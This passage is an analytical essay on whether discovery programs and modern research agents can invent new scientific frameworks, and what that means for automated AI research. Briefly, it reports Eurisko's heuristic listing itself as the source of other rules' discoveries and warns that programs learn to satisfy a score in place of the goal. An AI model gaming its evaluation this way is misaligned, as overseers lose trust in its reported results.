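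Here too, the examiner must not reveal a starting principle, such as the constant speed of light. A fair test would also provide experimental results on request, as long as physicists of the time could have obtained them.

### What the models of the past have managed

Several people have trained models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Nature, describes the results.

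Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the light quantum, which Einstein proposed in 1905 to explain the same effect. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books.

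For general relativity, Hla also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, in which a person inside the lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Success in this case would have been weaker evidence, because Einstein's theory grew out of that idea.

The failures are also weak evidence about stronger models. *GPT-1905*, a model of the same kind with a slightly later cutoff, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion, nearly 400 times as many. A model trained on so little text may fail at relativity for the same reason that it fails at ordinary physics problems. Researchers would need to show that it can solve the problems of its own period before attributing its failure at relativity to a lack of originality.

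Using more text also makes it harder to keep out material written after the cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, but 张 reports that the talkie team found a model with this cutoff could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents are sometimes misdated, and digitised collections contain errors and mixed-up material. For example, a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction.

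Such leaks can only help a model, so they do not explain the failures so far. They would cast doubt on a success, though, because a few sentences about Einstein in the training text might be enough to suggest the answer. Researchers want as much old text as possible, but the more they add, the harder it is to be sure that all of it is old.

Testing models on invented worlds avoids the problem of leaks. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, it arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. It had learned something about orbits but had not found what they have in common, which BACON looked for by searching for a constant. However, this was a specialised model, not an agent that could write down a formula and test it.

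In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts failures like these. He argues that language models can generalise from examples and derive consequences from assumptions, but are "structurally incapable" of inventing the assumptions. Hla's results fit this view, but they would look much the same if the models were just too weak. The prediction is also too broad if it covers every new explanation, since even Adam proposed explanations for what it observed. It is more plausible for explanations that need a new vocabulary, and a strong model with a clean 1905 training cutoff would be a good way to test that.

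### Verdict

Research agents reach the second step. Robin's proposal for ripasudil is the clearest example because people tested it on cells. The accepted AI Scientist paper is a much weaker example. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacteria matched a finding that researchers had already made but not yet published.

The agents described here have not clearly reached the third step. They can define any number of terms, but there is little evidence that any proved useful in later work. In the Epoch AI study, the models described their new mechanisms in detail, but the mechanisms did very little. Mullainathan does think that the AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture introduced some small new abstractions. These would be a better example of a new framework if mathematicians used them on other problems.

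No agent has reached the fourth step. Machina Mirabilis came closest of any model to a framework it had not learned, with a remark about pulses of light, but it did not build on that idea.

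## Can a program in principle change the framework it works in?

None of the programs described so far has clearly produced a new framework. If no program could, even in principle, the record would need no other explanation, and stronger models would not change it. The usual argument for this conclusion goes like this:

1. A program can only combine its primitives, the basic symbols and operations it starts with.
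2. The space of things it can produce is therefore fixed before it runs.
3. A new framework would lie outside that space.
4. So a program can explore a framework but never change it.

The argument applies to the toy program from the opening section, whose grid did not contain the law for a gas at fixed pressure, and to the robot scientist Adam, whose hypotheses could only pair a gene with an enzyme.

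### Everything expressible, almost nothing reachable

It fits much less well when a program works in a *universal* language, one that can express any procedure a computer can carry out. LISP, the language of AM and Eurisko, is universal, and so are the languages in which research agents write their code. The space of LISP programs is fixed, but it contains a program for every law that a computer can calculate, stated in any variables, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The space therefore already contains any framework that someone could write down precisely enough to calculate with.

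This does not help much in practice, because a search can cover only a tiny fraction of that space. Suppose a language has 32 symbols and the solution to a problem is a program 21 symbols long. There are 32²¹, or about 4 × 10³¹, strings of that length, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 10¹⁵ years to try them all.

If 18 of the 21 symbols form three blocks of six, and someone gives each block a name, the solution becomes six symbols long in a vocabulary of 35. There are 35⁶ strings of that length, about 1.8 billion, and searching them takes two seconds. Like the invented relation "parent" in the section on Adam, the names only shorten what the language could already express.

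New names save time only if the program can recognise a good block before it has solved the problem. There are about a billion possible blocks of six symbols, and trying every set of three would take more work than the original search.

Graeme Ritchie, who had criticised the published account of AM in 1984, later defined the difference between expressible and reachable concepts. His *A closer look at creativity as search* separates the concepts a system could reach with unlimited search from those it can reach in *m* steps. A program in a universal language may be able to reach every concept with unlimited search but very few in *m* steps.

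Language models raise the same issue in terms of probability. Cao and Yang cite a theorem about systems that retrain themselves: if retraining never adds to the set of things a system can generate, the system can't discover anything outside that set. But a language model normally gives every possible next word or symbol some probability, however small, so it can in principle generate any text. The theorem is more restrictive when the software that picks the next word discards the unlikely ones, as it often does, because some texts then become impossible to generate.

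In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi defend a version of the fixed-space argument for today's agents. They grant that an agent able to write its own tools could, in theory, transform the space it works in. But a language model writes those tools, and they conclude that a model of human language can only fill gaps in the existing space. This inference is weak because human language can express new ideas. Einstein, for example, used German and ordinary algebra to present special relativity, which went beyond the physics of 1904. They would also need to show that models stay close to what people have already said, which is a matter of probability and may change with training.

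### Exploring the rules

Boden described transformation as changing the rules of a conceptual space, but did not say exactly what the rules were. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, gives a formal version with four main parts:

- The *universe*, *U*, contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished.
- The *rules*, *R*, pick out the part of the universe that counts as the conceptual space, such as everything that would pass as a chorale in the style of Bach.
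- The *traversal strategy*, *T*, is how a particular creator gets from one concept to the next.
- The *evaluation*, *E*, picks out the concepts worth having.

Boden had not separated the rules (*R*) from the technique for working within them (*T*). In Wiggins's example, an expert organist who can harmonise a tune in Bach's style at sight and a student who struggles to do the same follow the same rules but use different techniques. The separation also allows for a concept that the rules permit but the creator's technique never reaches.

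Transformation can therefore mean changing *R* or changing *T*. Kekulé changed *R* when he allowed carbon atoms to form rings. The student who learns a better way to harmonise changes only *T*, and may write chorales that were out of reach before, but the style stays the same.

Wiggins then points out that *R* and *T* are themselves expressions in some language. A creator can therefore search through possible rules as it searches through possible chorales, with a strategy and an evaluation for that search too, which makes transformation a form of exploration one level up. In the simplest case, a change of rules is worthwhile if it adds at least one concept that *E* values and that the old rules left out. Kekulé's ring passed this test because chemists judged it by whether it explained the chemical data, as they had judged strings of carbon.

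The scheme also helps show when a change is needed. Wiggins calls it *conceptual uninspiration* when the space contains nothing of value, and *generative uninspiration* when it does but the creator's technique can't find it. The toy program's space is small enough to distinguish the two, because trying all 49 formulas shows that none works. In a large space, a failed search doesn't show which problem is present. The research agent that tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data mistook a poor search for an empty space when it wrote a paper arguing that no detector could exist.

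### One Eurisko edit in these terms

When Eurisko replaced AND with OR in its heuristic H12, it changed part of its own traversal strategy, *T*, which consists of the heuristics that guide its work on numbers or spaceships. Its Worth scores are its *E*. It made the edit by searching one level up, among possible heuristics. The edited rule did not let Eurisko reach anything valuable, so the change was not worth making by Wiggins's test, and Eurisko deleted the rule.

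The rules that Eurisko then wrote against such edits operate a further level up, because they change how it searches for heuristics and do not deal with numbers or spaceships. Wiggins asks what it would mean to apply the same step to the transformational level, but leaves the question for later. Eurisko had done this two decades earlier, because its heuristics could work on one another without limit.

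None of this changed *R*, because Lenat's format still determined what counted as a unit and what a heuristic could look like. Eurisko came closer when its search left the accepted space of flat chips and produced the memory cell that would work only on a Möbius strip. Wiggins calls this *aberration* and considers it necessary for transformation, since a creator that never leaves the accepted space has no reason to change the rules. Whether such a result leads to new rules depends on who evaluates it, and chip makers had no use for this one.

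Wiggins adds that a creator must in some sense be aware of its rules to search through alternatives to them. Otherwise, it can change them only by lucky accident. Eurisko met a modest form of this condition because its rules were stored where other rules could read them. A language model can't read its own weights, but it can write out the conventions of a field and propose dropping one.

### Does this abolish Boden's distinction?

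If changing the rules is a search through a space of rules, it requires no process that programs lack. This would weaken the fixed-space argument in one respect, because the argument relies on a contrast between exploring a space and changing it.

After Ritchie's repairs to Wiggins's scheme, a very small change can meet the formal definition of transformation. Wiggins's upper level sorts possible systems into acceptable, valuable and reachable ones, but doesn't specify how a particular new system replaces the old one. Ritchie fills this gap by defining a *revision* as any different system that the upper level can reach from the present one, and a *transformation* as a revision that changes the ratings of what counts as acceptable. He notes that the change could concern a single concept. His ratings run from 0 to 1, and anything above a half counts as inside the space, so moving one concept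 from 0.8 to 0.9 would qualify as a transformation even though the space stays the same.

The scheme also leaves open where *R* comes from. Letting the toy program add a constant changes the rules if *R* is "products of powers", but only the technique if *R* is "any formula in two variables". Wiggins answers that *R* is what a community agrees on. That works for chemists in Kekulé's time, but a program running alone has only the *R* that its builder or analyst chooses.

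Wiggins makes Boden's distinction more precise by requiring anyone who claims that a program transformed its space to say which rules it changed and to identify something valuable that the old rules excluded. How much the change matters must still be judged separately.

### Who chooses the representation?

Even if a program can search for representations, people may have done the hard part before it starts. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticized BACON on these grounds, along with the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies between descriptions its users have written.

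Chalmers and colleagues also reject the idea that a separate module could one day turn raw observations into tidy columns and hand them to a program like BACON. They argue that describing a situation can't be separated from reasoning about it, because people see a situation differently depending on what they are trying to do with it, and revise their description as they go.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter offered their own model, Copycat, which builds its descriptions while it looks for an analogy. It comes from Hofstadter's work on letter-string puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *mrrjjj* change to? Someone who sees groups of letters may answer *mrrkkk*. Someone who notices that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3 may answer *mrrjjjj*. The puzzle doesn't mention lengths, so the solver has to decide that they matter.

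Unlike BACON, the critics' programs select what to notice while they work, though on a small scale. But they select from a fixed set of options. Burns's (1995) review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* raises the possible criticism that the designer writes in advance all the small pieces of code that do the noticing. A program can choose to count letters, for example, because its builder thought of counting.

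Simon replied that formulating a problem is a search like any other. He had little evidence for this in 1987, but a program called KEKADA soon provided some.

### KEKADA and the biochemist's surprises

*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes KEKADA, a program that decides what to investigate by looking for surprising results. Before each experiment, it predicts a result, for example that a reaction will produce urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units. A person then supplies the actual result. If the rate is 20, KEKADA drops its current goal and investigates the discrepancy.

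Its best-documented run follows Hans Krebs's 1933 work on amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It began with one surprising finding, that the amino acid ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices.

1. KEKADA tried to make the effect stronger and failed. It then tested other amino acids, found that they produced ammonia too, and turned to the general reaction.
2. It knew three proposed mechanisms for such reactions and tested the one that uses oxygen. It chose the amino acid alanine for this because alanine is cheap and reactive. The results fitted.
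3. While collecting data on more amino acids, it found that glutamic acid produced less of one product, a keto acid, than expected. Glutamic acid became the new subject.
4. It added arsenite, a poison that should block any side reaction using up the keto acid, and expected no effect on the ammonia. Both products increased, which was another surprise.
5. After a wrong guess about related acids, it tested whether ammonia was taking part in a side reaction. It mixed glutamic acid with ammonia and got glutamine, a substance that nobody in 1933 had known to play a part in metabolism.

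KEKADA's user set only its first question, and the program changed its question three times before it reached the glutamine reaction. This is good evidence for part of Simon's claim, that choosing the next question can be a search guided by a simple rule about surprises. The research agents in the previous section, which kept their original questions long after their methods had failed, could have benefited from such a rule.

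The evidence that a program can choose its own representation is much weaker. A person described each experiment to KEKADA as substances, concentrations, tissue and acidity, and told it which substances belonged to which chemical families. KEKADA could detect a surprise only in quantities it had predicted, so it would have missed a change such as the liquid turning blue. Kulkarni and Simon also took its strategies from records of how scientists behaved. Of its 43 heuristics, 28 applied to any field and 15 to a particular one such as biochemistry.

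KEKADA also rediscovered the cycle by which the body makes urea, the structure of alcohol and the link between magnetism and electric current, so its strategies were not tailored to a single problem. All of these are rediscoveries, the first step on the scale. Kulkarni and Simon say that KEKADA would not make a good experimental scientist as it stood, mainly because scientists use many more heuristics.

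### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang (2026) accept that programs can search extremely well but identify two obstacles. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing new primitives and keeping them for later use, and the *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging which ones deserve to be kept. Both difficulties arose in the example of the named blocks, where the search became short only after somebody had defined the right blocks and recognised them as right.

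Programs can already change their own framework on a small scale. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, which solves a set of programming tasks, looks for fragments that recur in its solutions, and turns them into named functions that it uses on later tasks. A fragment that recurs in solutions to easy problems is reasonably likely to help with hard ones. But people choose DreamCoder's tasks and the test for success, so the new functions help only within a family of problems that people have already defined.

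Part of the verifier gap is delay. A drug may need years of trials, but we know what would count as success. A new concept is harder to verify because most of its value may come from questions that nobody can yet ask.

A program may need data on several gases to identify the advantage of an absolute temperature scale. For one gas at fixed pressure, the volume *V* at a Celsius temperature *t* follows *V* = *a* + *bt*, or equivalently *V* = *c*(*t* + 273). Each formula needs two numbers, so a program that scores fit and length has no reason to prefer the second. For ten gases, separate straight lines need twenty numbers, while the absolute scale needs eleven, one for each gas and the shared 273. With data on all ten, a program could identify the new scale as worth keeping.

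Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac published the gas law in 1802. About half a century later, physicists worked out that an engine running between a hot and a cold body can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot) of the heat into work, a formula that holds only for absolute temperatures. No score available in 1802 could have included this result.

Still, the program would have kept the scale for the smaller reason, and the scale would then have been available when engines came up. A program can therefore judge a concept worth keeping without predicting all its later uses. Cao and Yang propose something like this, using easily computed measures such as how much a concept shortens the description of known data, or how well it predicts data held back from the program. They warn that programs will learn to satisfy the measure instead of the goal, as Eurisko's heuristic did when it listed itself as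 the source of other rules' discoveries, so the estimate has to be corrected whenever real results arrive.

The verifier gap is therefore most serious for concepts with no early use. Cao and Yang sort current systems into four levels by how much control each has over its vocabulary and evaluation. They put FunSearch on the second level, because its vocabulary and score are fixed, and DreamCoder and The AI Scientist on the third. They place none on the top level, where a system would revise both its vocabulary and its evaluation.

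### Do scientists manage this alone?

Individual scientists invent terms, as Joseph Black did with specific heat and Kekulé with the benzene ring, but they start with a great deal that others invented. Cao and Yang ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics, but had seen five apples, seven chairs and three people, would come up with the concept of number. They say no current system would. But children learn to count from adults, and few people would pass this test without being taught.

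Scientists close the verifier gap collectively. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and general relativity, which depends on it, came in 1915. In the sixty years between, mathematicians kept working on the geometry for reasons of their own. Cao and Yang say scientists cope with the gap this way, with many curious people pursuing ideas that look unpromising and the community finding out later which ones were useful. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly adopt an account in which creativity in general needs a set of peers who decide what to preserve.

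A fair requirement for saying that a program has changed a framework, then, is that it invents a concept, has some reason at the time to keep it, and records it in a form that other people or programs can use. Requiring it to recognise the concept's full value as well would be unfair. A thousand copies of one model would be a poor substitute for a scientific community, though, because they would tend to favour the same ideas.

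### What is left of the argument

Programs only combine their primitives and the data they receive. If brains are physical systems, something similar is true of neurons, so it doesn't follow from this alone that people can do something programs can't.

The search space is also fixed, which limits programs with a narrow language. No amount of computing would have given BACON an atomic theory or let Adam propose a new kind of reaction. If a program writes in a universal language, its space does contain new frameworks, but they are usually too far away for blind search to reach. Whether a particular program can reach them depends on its vocabulary and how it evaluates candidates.

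The evidence a program can gather still limits, in principle, which frameworks it has reason to adopt. Lenat's example of a program confined to simulated Newtonian physics holds in a narrower form. The program could write down Einstein's equations, but its measurements would give it no reason to prefer them.

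## How far does this record carry over to automated AI research?

If nothing in principle stops a program from changing its framework, the case against automated AI research has to rest on the record. The argument is that past programs stayed within the frameworks they were given, so AI systems that do AI research will also refine today's methods without replacing them. Whether this is right matters a great deal to AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says their work could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

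### How much eight failures prove

If BACON, AM, Eurisko, Meta-DENDRAL, Adam, HR, FunSearch and AutoML-Zero each had the same independent chance *p* of producing a new framework, the probability that all eight would fail is (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Chance for each program | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

These figures are only illustrative, but eight failures are strong evidence against a high chance of success and almost no evidence against a low one. If each program had a 10 per cent chance of success, a run of failures would have to reach 29 before its probability fell below 5 per cent.

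The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the programs were not independent of each other and differed in what they could represent. Lenat wrote both AM and Eurisko, and based Eurisko on ideas from AM. If the eight programs amounted to three independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, all three would fail 12.5 per cent of the time. BACON and Adam had no chance, because their representations could not express a new framework, so their failures are not evidence about a system that can express one.

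Automated research might also produce a paradigm-shifting idea even if each attempt has a low chance of success. Anthropic says such ideas in AI arrive years apart, and gives as examples the transformer, the design behind current language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input. Researchers publish many thousands of machine-learning papers between one such idea and the next, so the chance that any one human project produces one must be tiny. If that chance is one in a thousand, eight projects would all fail 99 per cent of the time, whether people or machines ran them, but a thousand independent projects would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

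Laboratories are starting to work on that scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. But a thousand projects run by copies of one model are far from independent, and someone still has to recognise which one matters.

The reasons for the failures are therefore more useful than their number. If the old programs failed because of limitations that today's systems don't have, the record carries over poorly.

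### Computing power, knowledge and code

Computing power is the most obvious difference. Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours on a Lisp machine, a computer designed to run Lisp programs. At ten million operations a second, a generous estimate, that makes about 5 × 10¹³ operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, nearly a trillion times as many.

Even this increase makes little difference to blind search. In the 32-symbol language from the previous section, each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible programs by 32, so a trillion times more computing lets a search cover programs only about eight symbols longer. The computing was also used for learning to predict text rather than searching for new methods. It produced general knowledge, which none of the early programs had.

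That knowledge comes from people who worked inside the existing frameworks. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, calls this the bootstrap paradox and compares science to a search stuck in a *local optimum*, a framework that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better. An AI system trained on the resulting literature has no examples of the better framework, because nobody has written about it.

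Mabrok argues that the paradox is not fatal, mainly because the literature also contains ideas that scientists dropped or never applied. The standard theory of how wings produce lift, which Martin Kutta published in 1910, works for a wing with a single sharp trailing edge but fails for wings with several sharp edges or none, and for unsteady flow such as that around an insect's wing. Haithem Taha of the University of California, Irvine, derived a more general theory from Hertz's principle of least curvature, a nineteenth-century rule of mechanics that nobody had connected with lift. A system that has processed the whole literature could try old formalisms on current problems far more exhaustively than a person could.

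This is a good reason to expect more from language models than from BACON, though the connection would be combinational, in Boden's terms, before it led to anything transformational. Mabrok also claims that AI does not inherit what keeps scientists attached to a framework, but this is only half convincing. A model has no career to protect and did not spend years mastering one method, but it learned what sounds sensible from people with those attachments, and the dominant method takes up far more of its training text than abandoned methods do.

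Mabrok also sees a risk that AI will strengthen researchers' attachment to current methods. If AI makes work within those methods much faster, researchers give up more by leaving them. Taha spent years on the history and philosophy of mechanics without publishing anything from that work, and such a detour is harder to justify when everyone else is moving faster.

Unlike AutoML-Zero, research agents can write any learning algorithm that a computer can run, and they have become very good at writing code. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real software faults, rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it.

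### Who chooses the goal?

In other respects, automated AI research is still much like the older programs. King points out that people generally give a predictive AI system its problem, a fixed representation and an outside measure of success. Research agents are no longer limited to a fixed representation, but people usually still give them the problem and the measure of success.

In Anthropic's best example of open-ended research, the problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one during training. The score was 0 if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A team of agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people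 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

OpenAI says its staff set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives newer OpenAI figures, in which agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks for running models. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) celebrates November's mathematical proofs but adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

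Humans' advantage in research judgement may be temporary. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had led a project on a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. The judge, another copy of Claude that knew how the project had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Both tests also concern only the next step in a project, whereas a new framework usually begins with the choice of project.

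The greatest similarity is that quick feedback rewards small gains. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The model can see at once from the running time whether each change helped, as Eurisko could from simulated battles.

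Relying on a score can also make a researcher stop too early. Max Planck had a formula for the radiation from hot objects that fitted the experiments well, but 张 recounts that Planck kept asking what lay behind it and arrived at the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. Scoring a program on fit would not have rewarded it for continuing. Sendhil Mullainathan therefore wants scores to cover a theory's simplicity and the range of things it explains, as well as its predictive accuracy.

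Machine learning has one advantage over physics here. Zahavy argues that finding patterns in data cannot explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity, because he had so little data to work with. AI researchers can generate as much data about learning algorithms as they can afford. However, most of the experiments they can afford to run often are small, and small experiments can favour the wrong framework.

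### When networks learned their own features

Computer vision is a good example. Until about 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs worked in two stages. People designed the *features*, such as the number of edges running in each direction in each patch of the image. An algorithm then learned which combinations of features indicated a cat or a car, and researchers improved the programs by designing better features.

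A convolutional neural network learns its features from the pixels. This was a new framework on the four-step scale, because it changed what researchers had to specify. Instead of working out which features identify a cat, they worked out which network and data would let those features be learned. The same approach then worked for speech and translation, where experts had designed quite different features. Researchers could also ask new questions, such as whether features learned for one task would help with another.

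Early benchmark results for such networks were mixed. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained them to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s, and by 1998 the networks were about as accurate as the best alternatives. But on Caltech-101, a popular test in the 2000s that used photographs of objects, programs typically learned each category from 15 or 30 pictures, and hand-made features generally did better. An automated researcher told to raise the Caltech-101 score in 2006 would probably have worked on hand-made features, as most people did.

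Larger data sets and faster processors changed the balance. The ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton left the right label out of its five guesses for about 15 per cent of the test images, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. The earlier scores had been accurate, but they came from a contest too small for the new framework to win.

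A better-designed search could have predicted this. Plotting accuracy against the number of training images might have shown that learned features gained more from extra data. But somebody would have had to decide that the slope of the curve mattered more than the score, and pay for experiments that the old framework did not need.

The transformer did not have this problem. In 2017 it scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, against a previous best of 26.4, and took less computation to train, so an automated researcher that had thought of it would have kept it. But it retained learned features and training by gradients, so it changed much less of the framework. These two cases suggest that benchmarks work well for identifying new designs but less well for identifying new ways of posing the problem, though they are too few to establish a rule.

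### What the laboratories expect

Clark puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. He thinks that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may not need to for this, because the field mostly advances by enlarging a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If current trends continue, he thinks models may also become creative enough to replace people in proposing new research directions.

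Clark also acknowledges evidence against his view. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a famously surprising move, Move 37, against one of the world's best Go players. Clark counts it as a mildly bad sign that, ten years later, no more impressive flash of insight had replaced it as the standard example. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he names paradigm-shifting insights as the area where his evidence is thin.

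Anthropic's account, which Clark co-wrote, is similar. It adds that research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends, might be "just another AI capability that AI systems fail at for a time". OpenAI says it has already reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

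There is good evidence that AI is speeding up the refinement of current methods. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved twice as fast in the past year as before, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with code. It stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public.

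Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that the laboratories are measuring the right thing. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks whose success is easy to check. Kapoor and his colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones, and cite the study in which expert reviewers rejected two papers by research agents. Kapoor also worked on that study, so it is not independent support for his position. He and his colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, which could prove them wrong.

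The distinction between results that are easy to check and those that are hard to check explains much of the record. Proofs are easy to check, and AI systems have produced extraordinary ones, while the value of a new framework is among the hardest things in science to check. But the distinction does not explain why the agents that Owen and Bye describe, which had a clear score to improve, achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human invention. Ease of checking helps most when each attempt takes few resources and the results are not noisy, and neither is true of testing a new training method.

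How much this matters for the pace of AI depends on whether current methods keep improving. While they do, systems that only refine them can still accelerate research, as Clark and Anthropic argue. Anthropic also describes a future, which it considers unlikely, in which the gains from more data and computing level off. It says further progress could then require a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. AI systems would then need to produce such ideas, and this is the ability for which the old programs and the new agents have so far provided the least evidence.
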